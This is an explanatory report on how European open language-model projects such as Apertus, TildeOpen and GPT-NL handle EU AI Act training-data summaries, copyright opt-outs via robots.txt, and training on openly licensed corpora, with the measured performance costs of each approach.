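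Two changes could still affect public projects. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now solely supervises an AI system if its provider also made the underlying model. That would cover an assistant that OpenEuroLLM built on its own model. The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, and an open-source release affects which corrective measures are reasonable. The ban has little bearing on a model that takes images only as input, but it would matter if a later version generated them.

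### What belongs in the training-content summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a three-part form. The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of each kind of data in very broad ranges. For text, the top range is over 10 trillion tokens. The second part lists the data sources, and the third covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

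How much providers must disclose about their data depends on where it came from. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training, such as text or images, and link to it where possible. For commercially licensed data, they need only disclose that they licensed it and what type it was.

The Commission asks for the most detail about a provider's own web crawling. The provider must give the crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the collection period and the types of website visited. It must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

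That domain list is of limited use to website owners because the crawling questions exclude public datasets compiled by third parties. The Commission gives Common Crawl as an example. A developer that trains entirely on filtered copies of Common Crawl has to name those datasets but not list any domains. A newspaper that wants to know whether its site was included then has to download a dataset and search it, which is possible but not easy. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer individual questions about unlisted domains.

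### The Apertus 1.5 summary

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the four models in the Apertus 1.5 release. It follows the Commission's form and includes information the form does not require, but it has some gaps.

| Item | What the Commission asks for | What the institute provides |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | Name and contact details, if the provider is outside the EU | Only the template's own instruction |
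| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Top range, and a figure of 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Names and links | 18 named datasets, six each for text, audio and images, with licences |
| Private datasets and user data | Whether the provider used them | "No" to both |
| Crawlers | If used, names, purpose, behaviour, dates and content | "Yes", with no details |
| Crawled domains | Top 10% | No list |
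| Synthetic data | If used, the kind of data and the models that generated it | "Yes", with no models named |
| Code of Practice | Whether the provider has signed | "No" |
| Opt-outs | Measures and protocols | Filtering by robots.txt, including older web copies |
| Illegal content | General description of measures | A toxicity filter for text; no specific check for images |

The institute could probably lawfully leave the authorised representative field blank. Switzerland is outside the EU, so Article 54 would normally require a representative, but its open-source exemption covers a model released under Apache 2.0 with public weights and trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. The institute should have stated this in the field, because readers cannot tell whether it relied on the exemption or overlooked the question. The exemption also depends on the licence terms qualifying as open source,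 and the institute's separate usage policy for the model could affect whether they do.

The crawler answer is harder to excuse, and the entry needs correcting whether or not the institute or a contractor crawled websites for this model. If they did, most of the answers about that crawling are missing, including the ones that would help a website owner most. But all 18 named datasets are public, so the institute may have ticked the wrong box. If the team did no crawling of its own, the correct answer was "No" and no list of domains was due.

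Synthetic data raises a similar problem. The Commission wants developers to name the models that generated it, partly to reveal when one developer has trained on another's output. The institute confirms that it or someone acting for it created such data, but does not name any model.

Some other entries are not quite consistent with each other. The institute says it strictly excludes data under share-alike licences, which oblige users to pass on the same terms. Yet it lists a speech dataset, People's Speech, as partly under such a licence and, unlike for two other datasets, does not say that it used only the compliant part. It also claims to respect machine-readable opt-outs by all websites, but for two image collections it removed only sites already on its list of known opt-outs. That list dates from January 2025, while the newest pretraining data is from April 2026. The institute gives 14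 July 2026 as the market date, which is ten days before the public release that CSCS announced and three days before the summary's last update.

However, the institute publishes a list of all its pretraining datasets on GitHub, including those too small for the Commission to require them to be listed. It also publishes much of the code that prepares the data, with the version 1.5 text pipelines still to come in July. Someone with enough time and storage can therefore check far more than the form alone allows.

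The AI Accountability Lab's grades reflect these strengths more than the gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the scoring method, which splits the template into 242 small questions, gives each answer 0, half a point or a full point, and weights the answers by importance. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, meaning how complete and clear the information is, and another for usefulness to people who want to act on it. The original Apertus summary scored highest of the first five, with an A and an A+. The lab later called it a role model in *Updates from Providers!* (2026).

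Version 1.5 fell to a B+ for transparency and kept its A+ for usefulness. Its transparency score for crawled data dropped from 100% for the first version to 80%, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. Yet the assessors gave it 100% for transparency on synthetic data and for the part on illegal content, where the institute describes only deduplication, format changes and other common preprocessing for images. These marks look generous. The grades also apply to the document, so a high grade does not confirm that the model was trained on the listed data.

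Among other European projects, the French model Luciole has an A and an A+ for its base version, and the Polish digital ministry's PLLuM has a B+ and a C+. Most large companies score lower. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider, including the Swiss institute, had disclosed which websites it crawled.

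The Code of Practice is voluntary, so the institute's "No" is not a breach. But signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance, while other providers must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The institute has published a document called "Apertus EU Code of Practice" and refers to it in the summary as "our Code of Practice", which someone reading quickly could easily take to mean that the institute had signed the EU's Code.

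On balance, Apertus 1.5 comes close to satisfying the summary requirement, and a page of corrections would fill most of the gaps. The copyright policy looks like a real attempt to meet Article 53(1)(c), since the developers searched for objections themselves and removed text in response.

### TildeOpen and Prelude

Tilde did much less about opt-outs. Bergmanis and colleagues explain that the company used established datasets instead of crawling the web, so it relies on the datasets' compilers to have dealt with rights holders' objections. Some of the data came from public-domain or permissively licensed collections, where the problem is smaller. Most came from large web datasets such as HPLT, MADLAD-400 and FineWeb 2, which the team acknowledges may contain protected material.

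Relying on a compiler is not automatically a breach, because the Commission's template allows a provider to report the opt-out methods of the third parties that supplied its data. But Article 53(1)(c) makes the provider responsible for identifying and respecting objections. To rely on compilers for this, Tilde would need to find out which objections each one recognised and when it checked for them. The paper names no opt-out protocols, so it describes trust in other organisations more than a policy of Tilde's own.

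The team also links its work to the Code of Practice. It limited how often the model saw each document, to reduce memorisation, and tested the result. Its argument about piracy is weaker. The Code asks developers to exclude websites known for copyright infringement, and the team cites its blacklists as meeting this. But it describes those lists as targeting disinformation and other harmful content, so they may not include pirate libraries.

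Bergmanis and colleagues present their detailed account of TildeOpen's data sources and filters as following the summary requirement in Article 53(1)(d). The account is in places more informative than the official form would be, but a research paper cannot replace the Commission's template, which the Act requires. The AI Accountability Lab lists TildeOpen neither among the summaries it has found nor among those it considers missing. The deadline depends on the model's release date in 2025, because models that reached the market before 2 August have until August 2027.

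Prelude has no such extension. OpenEuroLLM's summary is on the model card, next to the weights. The Commission wants the summary wherever people can get the model, but also on the provider's official website. The card satisfies Article 53(1)(d) only if it contains the information the template requires.

In the release announcement, OpenEuroLLM names nine sources, including the web collections DCLM, Nemotron-CC and HPLT 3.0, and links to repositories with a breakdown by language. This covers the template's central question about public datasets well, but a list of datasets would not be enough to complete the template. The announcement has no information on website opt-outs or illegal content, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence does not settle the rights to its training text. Judging by its name, one source, MultiSynt/MT, is probably machine-translated text. If the consortium produced it for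 this model, the template also requires the name of the translation model.

Publishing the training data lets rights holders search it, which no summary allows, but it does not replace the summary or the copyright policy. The consortium also planned to release a post-trained version within weeks. The summary must cover fine-tuning and alignment data, so OpenEuroLLM will have to extend it or write a second one for that release.

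## How are website opt-outs applied to text collected years earlier, and what does it cost?

The Apertus team applied website opt-outs retroactively to its web text, which EU law does not clearly require. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. In tests on small models, such filtering made almost no difference to general ability but may have reduced performance in medicine, though models that small are a poor guide to one with 70 billion parameters.

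### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Developers copy text when they download, clean and prepare it for training, and copying normally requires the rights holder's permission. The 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 4 is the exception with the machine-readable opt-out. It is open to anyone with lawful access to a work, and Yamada (2026) notes in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* that it covers commercial mining.

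Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot opt out. According to the directive's recitals, researchers had been unsure what they could legally mine, and lawmakers expected little harm to rights holders because only research bodies could use the exception.

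A university that relies on Article 3 could therefore train a model on a newspaper's public archive regardless of the rules in the newspaper's robots.txt. Universities and research institutes build many of the publicly funded models, so the scope of Article 3 matters a good deal to them.

### Does the research exception survive commercial use?

The best guidance comes from a German dispute over a photograph. LAION, a non-profit association, compiled a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. It downloaded one of Robert Kneschke's pictures from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading (law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). LAION then used an existing model to check whether the description matched the picture (Wolters Kluwer, *LAION Round 2*). Kneschke sued over the downloaded copy.

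The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) explains in English the court's reasoning that creating a dataset to give it away is non-commercial, even if other people use it commercially. The Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and agreed that LAION was a research organisation. The case is now before the German Federal Court of Justice.

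By analogy, a university that gives away a model under Apache 2.0 acts non-commercially even if a bank builds a product on the model. That reading is reasonable, but LAION published a dataset, not a model, and both Hamburg courts expressly left open how the law treats the AI training that follows, as Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026) note in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. The purpose must also be scientific research, which is easier to argue for Apertus than for a project whose funder wanted a model for small companies to adapt. A company such as Tilde could hardly claim the exception for a model it trains on its own account.

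Article 3 permits copying but not publication, so it gives a fully open project no right to republish its training text. The AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy refers specifically to Article 4 opt-outs and does not exempt universities that place a model on the EU market. A university might well defeat a copyright claim over its training copies by citing Article 3, but releasing the weights would be risky if it had relied on that article to ignore opt-outs.

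### Is robots.txt a valid objection?

Both Hamburg rulings concerned an objection that the photo agency had written in ordinary prose in its terms and conditions, rather than in a robots.txt file. The Regional Court suggested that this could count as machine-readable, since language models can now process such text. The Higher Regional Court disagreed. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the judges found a natural-language reservation insufficient for 2021, when LAION made its copy, and so applied Article 4 as well as Article 3. Wolters Kluwer sums up the test as "machine-actionable", meaning roughly that software must be able to act on the objection. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the Higher Regional Court's judgment was the first to examine machine-readability in any depth for AI.

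A robots.txt file should pass that test, since crawlers have been acting on such files for decades. It is less clear what the file expresses, because the owner may block a crawler for reasons unrelated to copyright. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) traces the history of these files and shows that large sites were blocking Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, as early as 2021, well before ChatGPT. Some of those owners may have just wanted less traffic. A publisher that blocks only OpenAI's crawler has arguably objected to one company rather than to mining in general.

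Robots.txt is also useless to anyone who doesn't control a website. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, gives the example of a small-scale creator whose work circulates by e-mail or file transfer, and points to signals embedded in the work, such as photo metadata, as an alternative. Translators have the same problem when their work appears on a client's site, because the client decides what goes into the file.

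The EU Court of Justice may not clear this up soon. In its first generative AI case, Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, recommended rejecting the two questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the mining exception generally covers training, according to the Spanish version of the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

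*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this general permission holds unless publishers opt out. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that it does not cover obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The judges are free to disagree with all of this, and Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges take his advice, they will rule on chatbot answers and leave training for another case. The German court may then have to deal with opt-outs first, or refer questions of its own to Luxembourg.

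### Does a new objection cover old copies?

Article 4 does not specify when the rights holder must object. On one view, a developer who lawfully copied a page in 2015 may keep it for as long as the mining requires, and a 2023 objection cannot make the earlier copying unlawful. The Higher Regional Court's approach fits this view, since the judges assessed the photo agency's objection by the standards of 2021.

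But few developers train on copies they made themselves in 2015. They download a dataset that someone else compiled, then copy it again as they clean and tokenize it. Each step is a new reproduction, and if the publisher has objected by then, a court could find that Article 4 no longer covers the new copy. On this argument, the date that matters for Apertus is when the Swiss team processed a page, not when Common Crawl collected it. This seems the stronger view for a team that starts work today, but the Hamburg courts had no reason to consider it, because the agency's website already prohibited automated downloading when LAION downloaded the photograph.

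Swiss law complicates this because Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act contains a separate exception for scientific research, with no opt-out. EPFL's technical report on Apertus refers readers to an analysis under Swiss law by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer (2025). The report lists both as advisers to the project, so theirs is not an outside opinion.

The Apertus team says it filters retroactively to respect the consent of data owners and to reduce the risk of breaking the law. It designed its filters to satisfy the data provisions of the EU AI Act "and similar regulations". The Act's recitals extend the copyright-policy duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Szpunar devotes a section of his opinion to the separate question of whether EU copyright law itself protects authors against training outside the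 EU.

Retroactive opt-out filtering is best understood as a cautious response to unsettled law. The Apertus team adopted it voluntarily, but a court could still require it.

### How the Apertus filter works

The team used the same procedure for all its web text, including the mathematical datasets:

1. Rank web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two large public datasets drawn from Common Crawl.
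2. Take the top one million domains from each ranking.
3. Download each domain's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. Some domains are in both rankings and others have gone offline, so there are fewer than two million files.
4. Look in each file for rules against any of 11 AI crawlers, among them OpenAI's GPTBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Google-Extended, and for rules that apply to all crawlers.
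5. If the file blocks at least one of them, delete the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
6. If there is no file to read, keep the text.

Step 5 is strict about crawlers as well as dates. If a site blocks only Huawei's PanguBot, the team still treats the block as an objection to AI training in general, including training by a Swiss university. The technical report is less clear about sites that block only some of their content. The main text describes removing only the blocked content, while an appendix describes removing all of the site's content. The main text is probably right, at least for rules that apply to all crawlers, because very many sites bar all crawlers from a login or search page, and deleting all of those sites would have removed far more than 8% of the text.

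Step 6 makes this an opt-out system in the full sense, since the team takes silence as permission.

FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the English data, shrank by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. FineWeb-2 shrank by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, with most of the loss in the major European languages. Publishers in smaller languages apparently block AI crawlers less often, so the filter removed little from the languages with the least text.

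Apertus still had enough text after the opt-outs were applied. The team trained on 15 trillion tokens in total, a third of what remained in FineWeb-2 alone, and in the larger languages it discarded most of the remaining text to keep only the best. The opt-outs may still have lowered the quality of the training data if the blocked sites had better text than whatever replaced them.

The technical report also counts the removed documents by crawler. These counts must cover only part of the data, because the 6.7 billion characters they give for English could not contain 400 billion tokens. Even so, more of the counted documents came from sites that block GPTBot than from sites that block CCBot, so some publishers block OpenAI but still allow Common Crawl. A developer who relies on Common Crawl to respect objections will keep receiving those publishers' new articles as well as their old ones.

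### One newspaper's path through the filter

An invented local newspaper, the *Harbour Post*, went online in 2012, and Common Crawl has been copying its articles since 2013. In August 2023 the editor reads about chatbots and adds two lines to robots.txt to block GPTBot. She has never heard of Common Crawl, so she doesn't block its crawler, which keeps visiting in compliance with robots.txt. By the end of 2024 the public datasets contain more than a decade of the paper's journalism.

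The *Post* ranks about 300,000th among English-language domains, so the Apertus team downloads its robots.txt file in January 2025. The team finds the rule against GPTBot and deletes all of the newspaper's text, including articles from 2014, before OpenAI existed. The editor doesn't have to contact anyone or know that Apertus is in development.

Small changes to the story would change the result:

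| If instead... | What happens to the *Post*'s articles |
|---|---|
| The editor adds the block in March 2025 | They stay, because the team checked in January |
| The paper ranks 1,200,000th | They stay, because the team never requests its file |
| The website has closed by January 2025 | They stay, because there is no file to read |
| The editor objects only in the terms of use | They stay, because the filter reads only robots.txt |
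| A blogger has reposted some of the articles | The *Post*'s own copies go and the blogger's stay |
| The editor blocks only Bytespider, to reduce traffic | They go, although the editor had no objection to AI training |

### Measuring the data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues tested how this kind of filtering affects a model. They are not independent of Apertus, since the team includes Antoine Bosselut, Martin Jaggi and Imanol Schlag, who lead that project. But they published evidence against filtering as well as for it.

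They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the sites that opted out:

gap = score with the opted-out text − score without it

A positive gap means filtering did harm. The team started from FineWeb-Edu and removed every document that robots.txt files blocked in January 2025, using the same list of crawlers as Apertus. News organisations, science and technology sites, and publishers of medical information were among the sites that lost the most documents. The overall mix of subjects barely changed, with slightly less news and science and slightly more text from personal blogs.

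The researchers then trained two identical 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the original text and the other the filtered text. On ten standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the original text averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8.

To test what would happen if the whole press opted out, the researchers also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. This third model averaged 42.6 (its ten published scores average 42.75, so there is a small error somewhere). It did no worse on questions about political claims or recent changes in the facts, where one would expect newspapers to matter most.

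Filtering did hurt performance on another benchmark, Pinocchio, which tests different types of factual knowledge. The filtered model was noticeably weaker on structural questions, which draw on tables, lists and databases, and on adversarial questions, which contain facts altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suspect that tables are common on the scientific and biomedical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims.

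A second experiment took less compute and was closer to how a public project might use licensed text. The team trained a model on filtered text, then ran a short final phase with either more filtered text or a mix that added back opted-out material from one field. Adding back news or mathematics and science text made no consistent difference, while medical text did, but only in the longer of the two runs.

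| Test | Training tokens | Without opted-out text | With it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general benchmarks | 100 billion | 42.8 | 42.5 | −0.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research), medical text added back | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 | −0.4 |
| PubMedQA, medical text added back | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 | +1.6 |
| Pinocchio, health and science questions, medical text added back | 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 | +0.6 |
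| Pinocchio, health and science questions, medical text added back | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 | +2.4 |

### What a model this small can show

The near-zero gap on general benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were too small to do well on many of the tests. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five answers gives 20%, the unfiltered model scored 20.8 and the filtered one 20.2. On MMLU, a broad exam where guessing among four answers gives 25%, both scored 32.0. If neither model has learned much of what a test measures, their scores can't show which was trained on better text.

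The filtered model's small lead also comes from a single benchmark, Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify which of two things a sentence refers to. The filtered model scored 57.5 against 52.2, though there is no obvious reason why removing the BBC and WebMD would help with that. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Fan and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and do not report how much two identical runs would differ, so the safest conclusion is that any general effect was too small to detect at this size.

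Knowledge of specific articles is a more sensitive test. The researchers wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model, got 89.8% without being shown the articles during the test. Large models can evidently learn the answers, from the articles themselves or from other coverage, so filtering could lower their scores more. The larger Apertus has about 47 times as many parameters as the test models, and the team trained it on 150 times as many tokens as the models in the main comparison. Nobody has trained an unfiltered version of it for comparison, which would have meant paying twice for the most expensive part of the project.

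The medical result needs care for the opposite reason. If the researchers used PubMedQA's standard set of 500 test questions, a gap of 1.6 points is eight questions. Fan and colleagues treat the 1.1-point rise in the Pinocchio score from adding mathematics and science text as noise, and the 2.4-point gain for medicine is not far above that. The excluded medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the filtered text, and the team mixed them in at the same proportion, roughly 0.2%. The model would have been trained on about 220 million tokens of extra medical text in the longer run and 22 million in the shorter one. Such small amounts could explain why the shorter run showed so little, but they also make a gain of 2.4 points look surprisingly large.

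Even so, a medical gap is plausible. Among the 50 most affected sites, those in medicine held about ten times as much text as those in news, and personal blogs are a poor substitute for medical journals. If a publicly funded project has money to license only one kind of material, these results favor medical publishers and suggest that it could add their text late in training.

### What the filter misses

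Removing a publisher's website from a dataset can leave behind copies of its articles from other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with text from three sites that had opted out. For nytimes.com, matching documents fell from 0.354% of the dataset to 0.267% after the opt-outs were applied, so about three-quarters of the matches remained. For medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%.

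Some of these matches are legitimate, because Medicalxpress.com republishes press releases and agency reports that other sites are equally free to carry. But the researchers also found *New York Times* articles copied onto blogs whose owners do not block crawlers, and a filter that works by web address cannot catch those. The model could still learn much of the news from copies and from other outlets' coverage, which helps explain why filtering reduced its performance so little. Better removal of copies would protect publishers more but might widen the performance gap.

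Smaller sites have less protection. The Apertus team never requested the robots.txt of a domain outside the top million in either ranking, so a village newspaper or an individual author's website could block every AI crawler by name and still end up in the training data. Each of these sites contributes little text, so the team could skip this check without much effect on the totals, but Article 4 applies regardless of how much a rights holder has written.

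The January 2025 files are also out of date for Apertus 1.5, which reused them for data that run to April 2026. Common Crawl will have respected blocks on its own crawler in the meantime, but that doesn't help a newspaper that blocked only GPTBot in March 2025. Its articles from before and after the block can all be in the new model's training data. The number of such newspapers is unknown, but blocking had been growing quickly since mid-2023. Fan and colleagues cite losses of 5% to 7% of tokens in three other web datasets for April 2024, compared with 8% in FineWeb-Edu nine months later, although differences between the datasets may explain some of the increase.

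New data sources add to the problem because the team drew up its list of domains from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and version 1.5 adds other collections. The Swiss National AI Institute says in general terms that it retroactively filtered its large pretraining datasets for opt-outs. In its notes on individual datasets, it mentions robots.txt filtering for FineWeb-2 and several others, but not for Nemotron-CC, a large web collection from the chip company Nvidia.

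Much of this would be easy to fix. The files are small, the team already has the software, and downloading two million of them again takes very little computing compared with a training run on 17 trillion tokens. A new ranking that included the added datasets would cover domains that the old one missed. Republished copies are harder to deal with, because someone would have to compare the text of the articles, and a blogger's copy does not always show who wrote the original.

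## Can a model be trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text?

A team can avoid most disputes over opt-outs by training only on text that is openly licensed, out of copyright or covered by an agreement with the rights holder. Under this stricter standard, a website owner's failure to opt out does not count as permission. Developers have trained 7-billion-parameter models on openly licensed text alone, and these perform about as well as models from 2023 and 2024 of the same size and training length. But there is too little of this text to train a model like Apertus without repeating it heavily, and the shortage is worst in small languages.

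The standard is especially attractive to fully open projects because an open licence lets them republish their training text, while the EU's text-and-data-mining exceptions do not. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets and models that disappeared after legal complaints, including GEITje, a Dutch model whose developer withdrew it because of its training text.

### Four collections and who paid for them

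*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presents a large collection of English text. Langlais and colleagues, most of them at the Paris company PleIAs, assembled Common Corpus, a multilingual collection. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt et al., 2025) extends the German part of Common Corpus. Van Oort and colleagues built the public part of GPT-NL's training text.

| Collection | Size | Languages | Licence rule | Public support | Source |
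|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, 30 sources | English | Open licences, including share-alike | Canada's research council and the US Department of Energy, alongside private funders | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | Nine with at least 10 billion tokens each, and many smaller | Open licences, including share-alike | French culture ministry, French state digital agency, Jean Zay supercomputer | Langlais and colleagues |
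| German Commons | 155 billion tokens, 41 sources | German | Open licences, including share-alike | German research ministry, state of Saxony, EU | Gienapp and colleagues |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | About 520 billion tokens, of which 36 billion are Dutch and 232 billion are code | Dutch, English, German, Danish | Public domain, CC0 and CC-BY only | Dutch economics ministry | van Oort and colleagues |

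The Common Pile and Common Corpus teams each call their own collection the largest. The two are close in storage size, with Common Corpus at 7.4 terabytes. Common Pile contains about 1 trillion tokens according to Langlais and colleagues, and about 2 trillion according to Gienapp and colleagues.

Most of the text comes from institutions that know what they hold and under what terms. US federal documents, German court rulings and parliamentary papers carry no copyright. Common Pile also includes patents, openly licensed research papers, program code and forum discussions. Municipal council documents are the largest Dutch source in GPT-NL's corpus, with 14.1 billion tokens.

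Old books and newspapers from libraries make up much of the rest. The National Library of Norway was early to try this. In *Operationalizing a National Digital Library*, Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues (2021) trained a Norwegian model on the library's digitised collections. It beat a multilingual model of the same type on several tasks, despite scanning errors in the text. The Dutch national library, KB, has supplied GPT-NL with copyright-free texts since 2024 and in return has a seat on the project's content board.

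Library text is mostly old. The main newspaper source in German Commons runs from 1671 to 1994. Van Oort and colleagues report that the Dutch part of Common Corpus, about 8 billion tokens, is mostly material about 140 years old. News and cultural works make up 82% of German Commons, while scientific text accounts for 0.5% and economic text for less than 0.1%.

The open web adds little modern text. Van Oort and colleagues searched seven Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. They removed pages with share-alike or other unsuitable licences and checked the largest websites by hand, which left 37 million words. Some of the rejected pages had a licence notice in the footer that covered only the site's icons.

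GPT-NL's developers therefore also negotiated for recent text. In July 2025 they announced an agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch news publishers, to use the archives of more than 30 titles. TNO expected the archives to double the amount of high-quality Dutch data. The archives and other partners' text together supplied about 25 billion Dutch tokens. The project publishes only descriptions of this material, so this part of its training data is licensed but not open.

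### When a licence label is wrong

Anyone can upload a scanned bestseller to a public archive and label it CC-BY. The label is invalid because only the rights holder can grant a licence, but a program that collects CC-BY files will include the book. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering. They used only sources where they were confident that the label came from the rights holder. They excluded OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is unreliable. They also rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts and instead hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material under an open licence.

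The other three teams were less strict. Langlais and colleagues relied on OpenAlex for most of their scientific text. GPT-NL took 48 billion tokens of OpenAlex text through Common Corpus, and these make up nearly a quarter of GPT-NL's English text. Gienapp and colleagues trusted the labels they found, and limited the risk by collecting mainly from libraries, universities and government agencies. But they also used the YouTube transcripts that Common Pile rejected, which make up almost three-quarters of the web section of German Commons and a good share of its modern German.

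A dataset's licence can be similarly misleading. FineWeb, the source of much of Apertus's English text, has an open licence, but this covers only the collection. The web pages in it still belong to whoever wrote them.

### Share-alike, copyright terms and synthetic text

GPT-NL's builders excluded Wikipedia because its share-alike terms might extend to a trained model. KL3M, an American collection that also excludes share-alike text, contains little except government documents. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller argues that this concern about share-alike terms is almost certainly mistaken, citing legal scholars who conclude that the terms do not apply to a model's weights.

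GPT-NL's position is also hard to apply consistently. Van Oort and colleagues accept CC-BY text, but if a model were an adaptation of its training text, the CC-BY duty to credit authors would apply to the model too. Authors are easy to credit in a published dataset, but working out which of them deserve credit for a particular answer from a model is an unsolved research problem.

Copyright also expires at different times in different countries. Common Pile's books are mostly in the US public domain, which in late 2024 included anything published before 1929. In the EU, copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A French novel from 1925 whose author died in 1960 has been free to use in the United States since 2021 but remains protected in France until the end of 2030, so a European team can't simply adopt an American list of public-domain books. Langlais and colleagues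 checked authors' lifespans where they could not rely on a library's assurance, and filtered their Dutch books by Dutch law.

The last difficulty is synthetic text, meaning text generated by another model. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it because it is legally unsettled whether a developer can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. Van Oort and colleagues allowed it if the facts came from a permitted source. They used a translation model to turn English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, and Microsoft's Phi-4 to rephrase sentences built from Wikidata. The two sources supply 7.5 billion tokens, about a fifth of the corpus's Dutch text. Translation leaves a model little room to insert someone else's prose, so the risk is probably small, but Common Pile's rule would exclude both sources.

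Common Corpus uses a model based on Meta's Llama 3 to correct scanning errors. Its builders acknowledge that the model can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages instead of correcting it.

### How well the Comma models perform

Kandpal and colleagues first compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their filtered version of Common Pile scored higher on every benchmark than those trained on three other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus. It also scored higher than the model trained on FineWeb, which represents good current practice with unlicensed web text, on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but it scored lower on most of the others and was notably weak on everyday common sense. The team links one of these weak results to a shortage of personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages,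 which people rarely publish under open licences.

The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, and compared them with models of the same size and training length:

| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Llama 1, MPT and three others | Best on more than half of the benchmarks, with a wide lead in programming |
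| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Llama 2, OLMo and DeepSeek LLM | Roughly level, and especially strong in programming and academic knowledge |

These results show that a useful model can be trained without unlicensed text. They are weaker evidence that the restriction doesn't hurt performance, because Comma benefited from what developers had learned about filtering since building the models it was compared with. The FineWeb test is fairer in this respect, and the open text did worse in that test more often than it did better. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most benchmarks.

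PleIAs trained two smaller models on Common Corpus, and Langlais and colleagues describe them as comparable to others of their size. That holds for grammar, where the 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 79.9%. On two tests of everyday reasoning, the PleIAs model scored 52.6% and 54.1%, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers to each question. Gemma scored 59.4% and 59.3%.

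### Two trillion tokens against fifteen

The Apertus team trained on 15 trillion tokens. Common Corpus, the largest of these collections by its builders' token count, has 2 trillion, which is 13% of that amount and leaves a gap of 13 trillion. To fill it by repetition, a developer would have to train on the whole collection

15 trillion ÷ 2 trillion = 7.5 times

Repeating training data a few times does little harm. A Norwegian team that went through its data two or three times considered this far from the limit, citing 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues aimed for at most six passes over any source in their first Comma run. Three passes over Common Corpus would give 6 trillion tokens and six would give 12 trillion, both fewer than Apertus was trained on.

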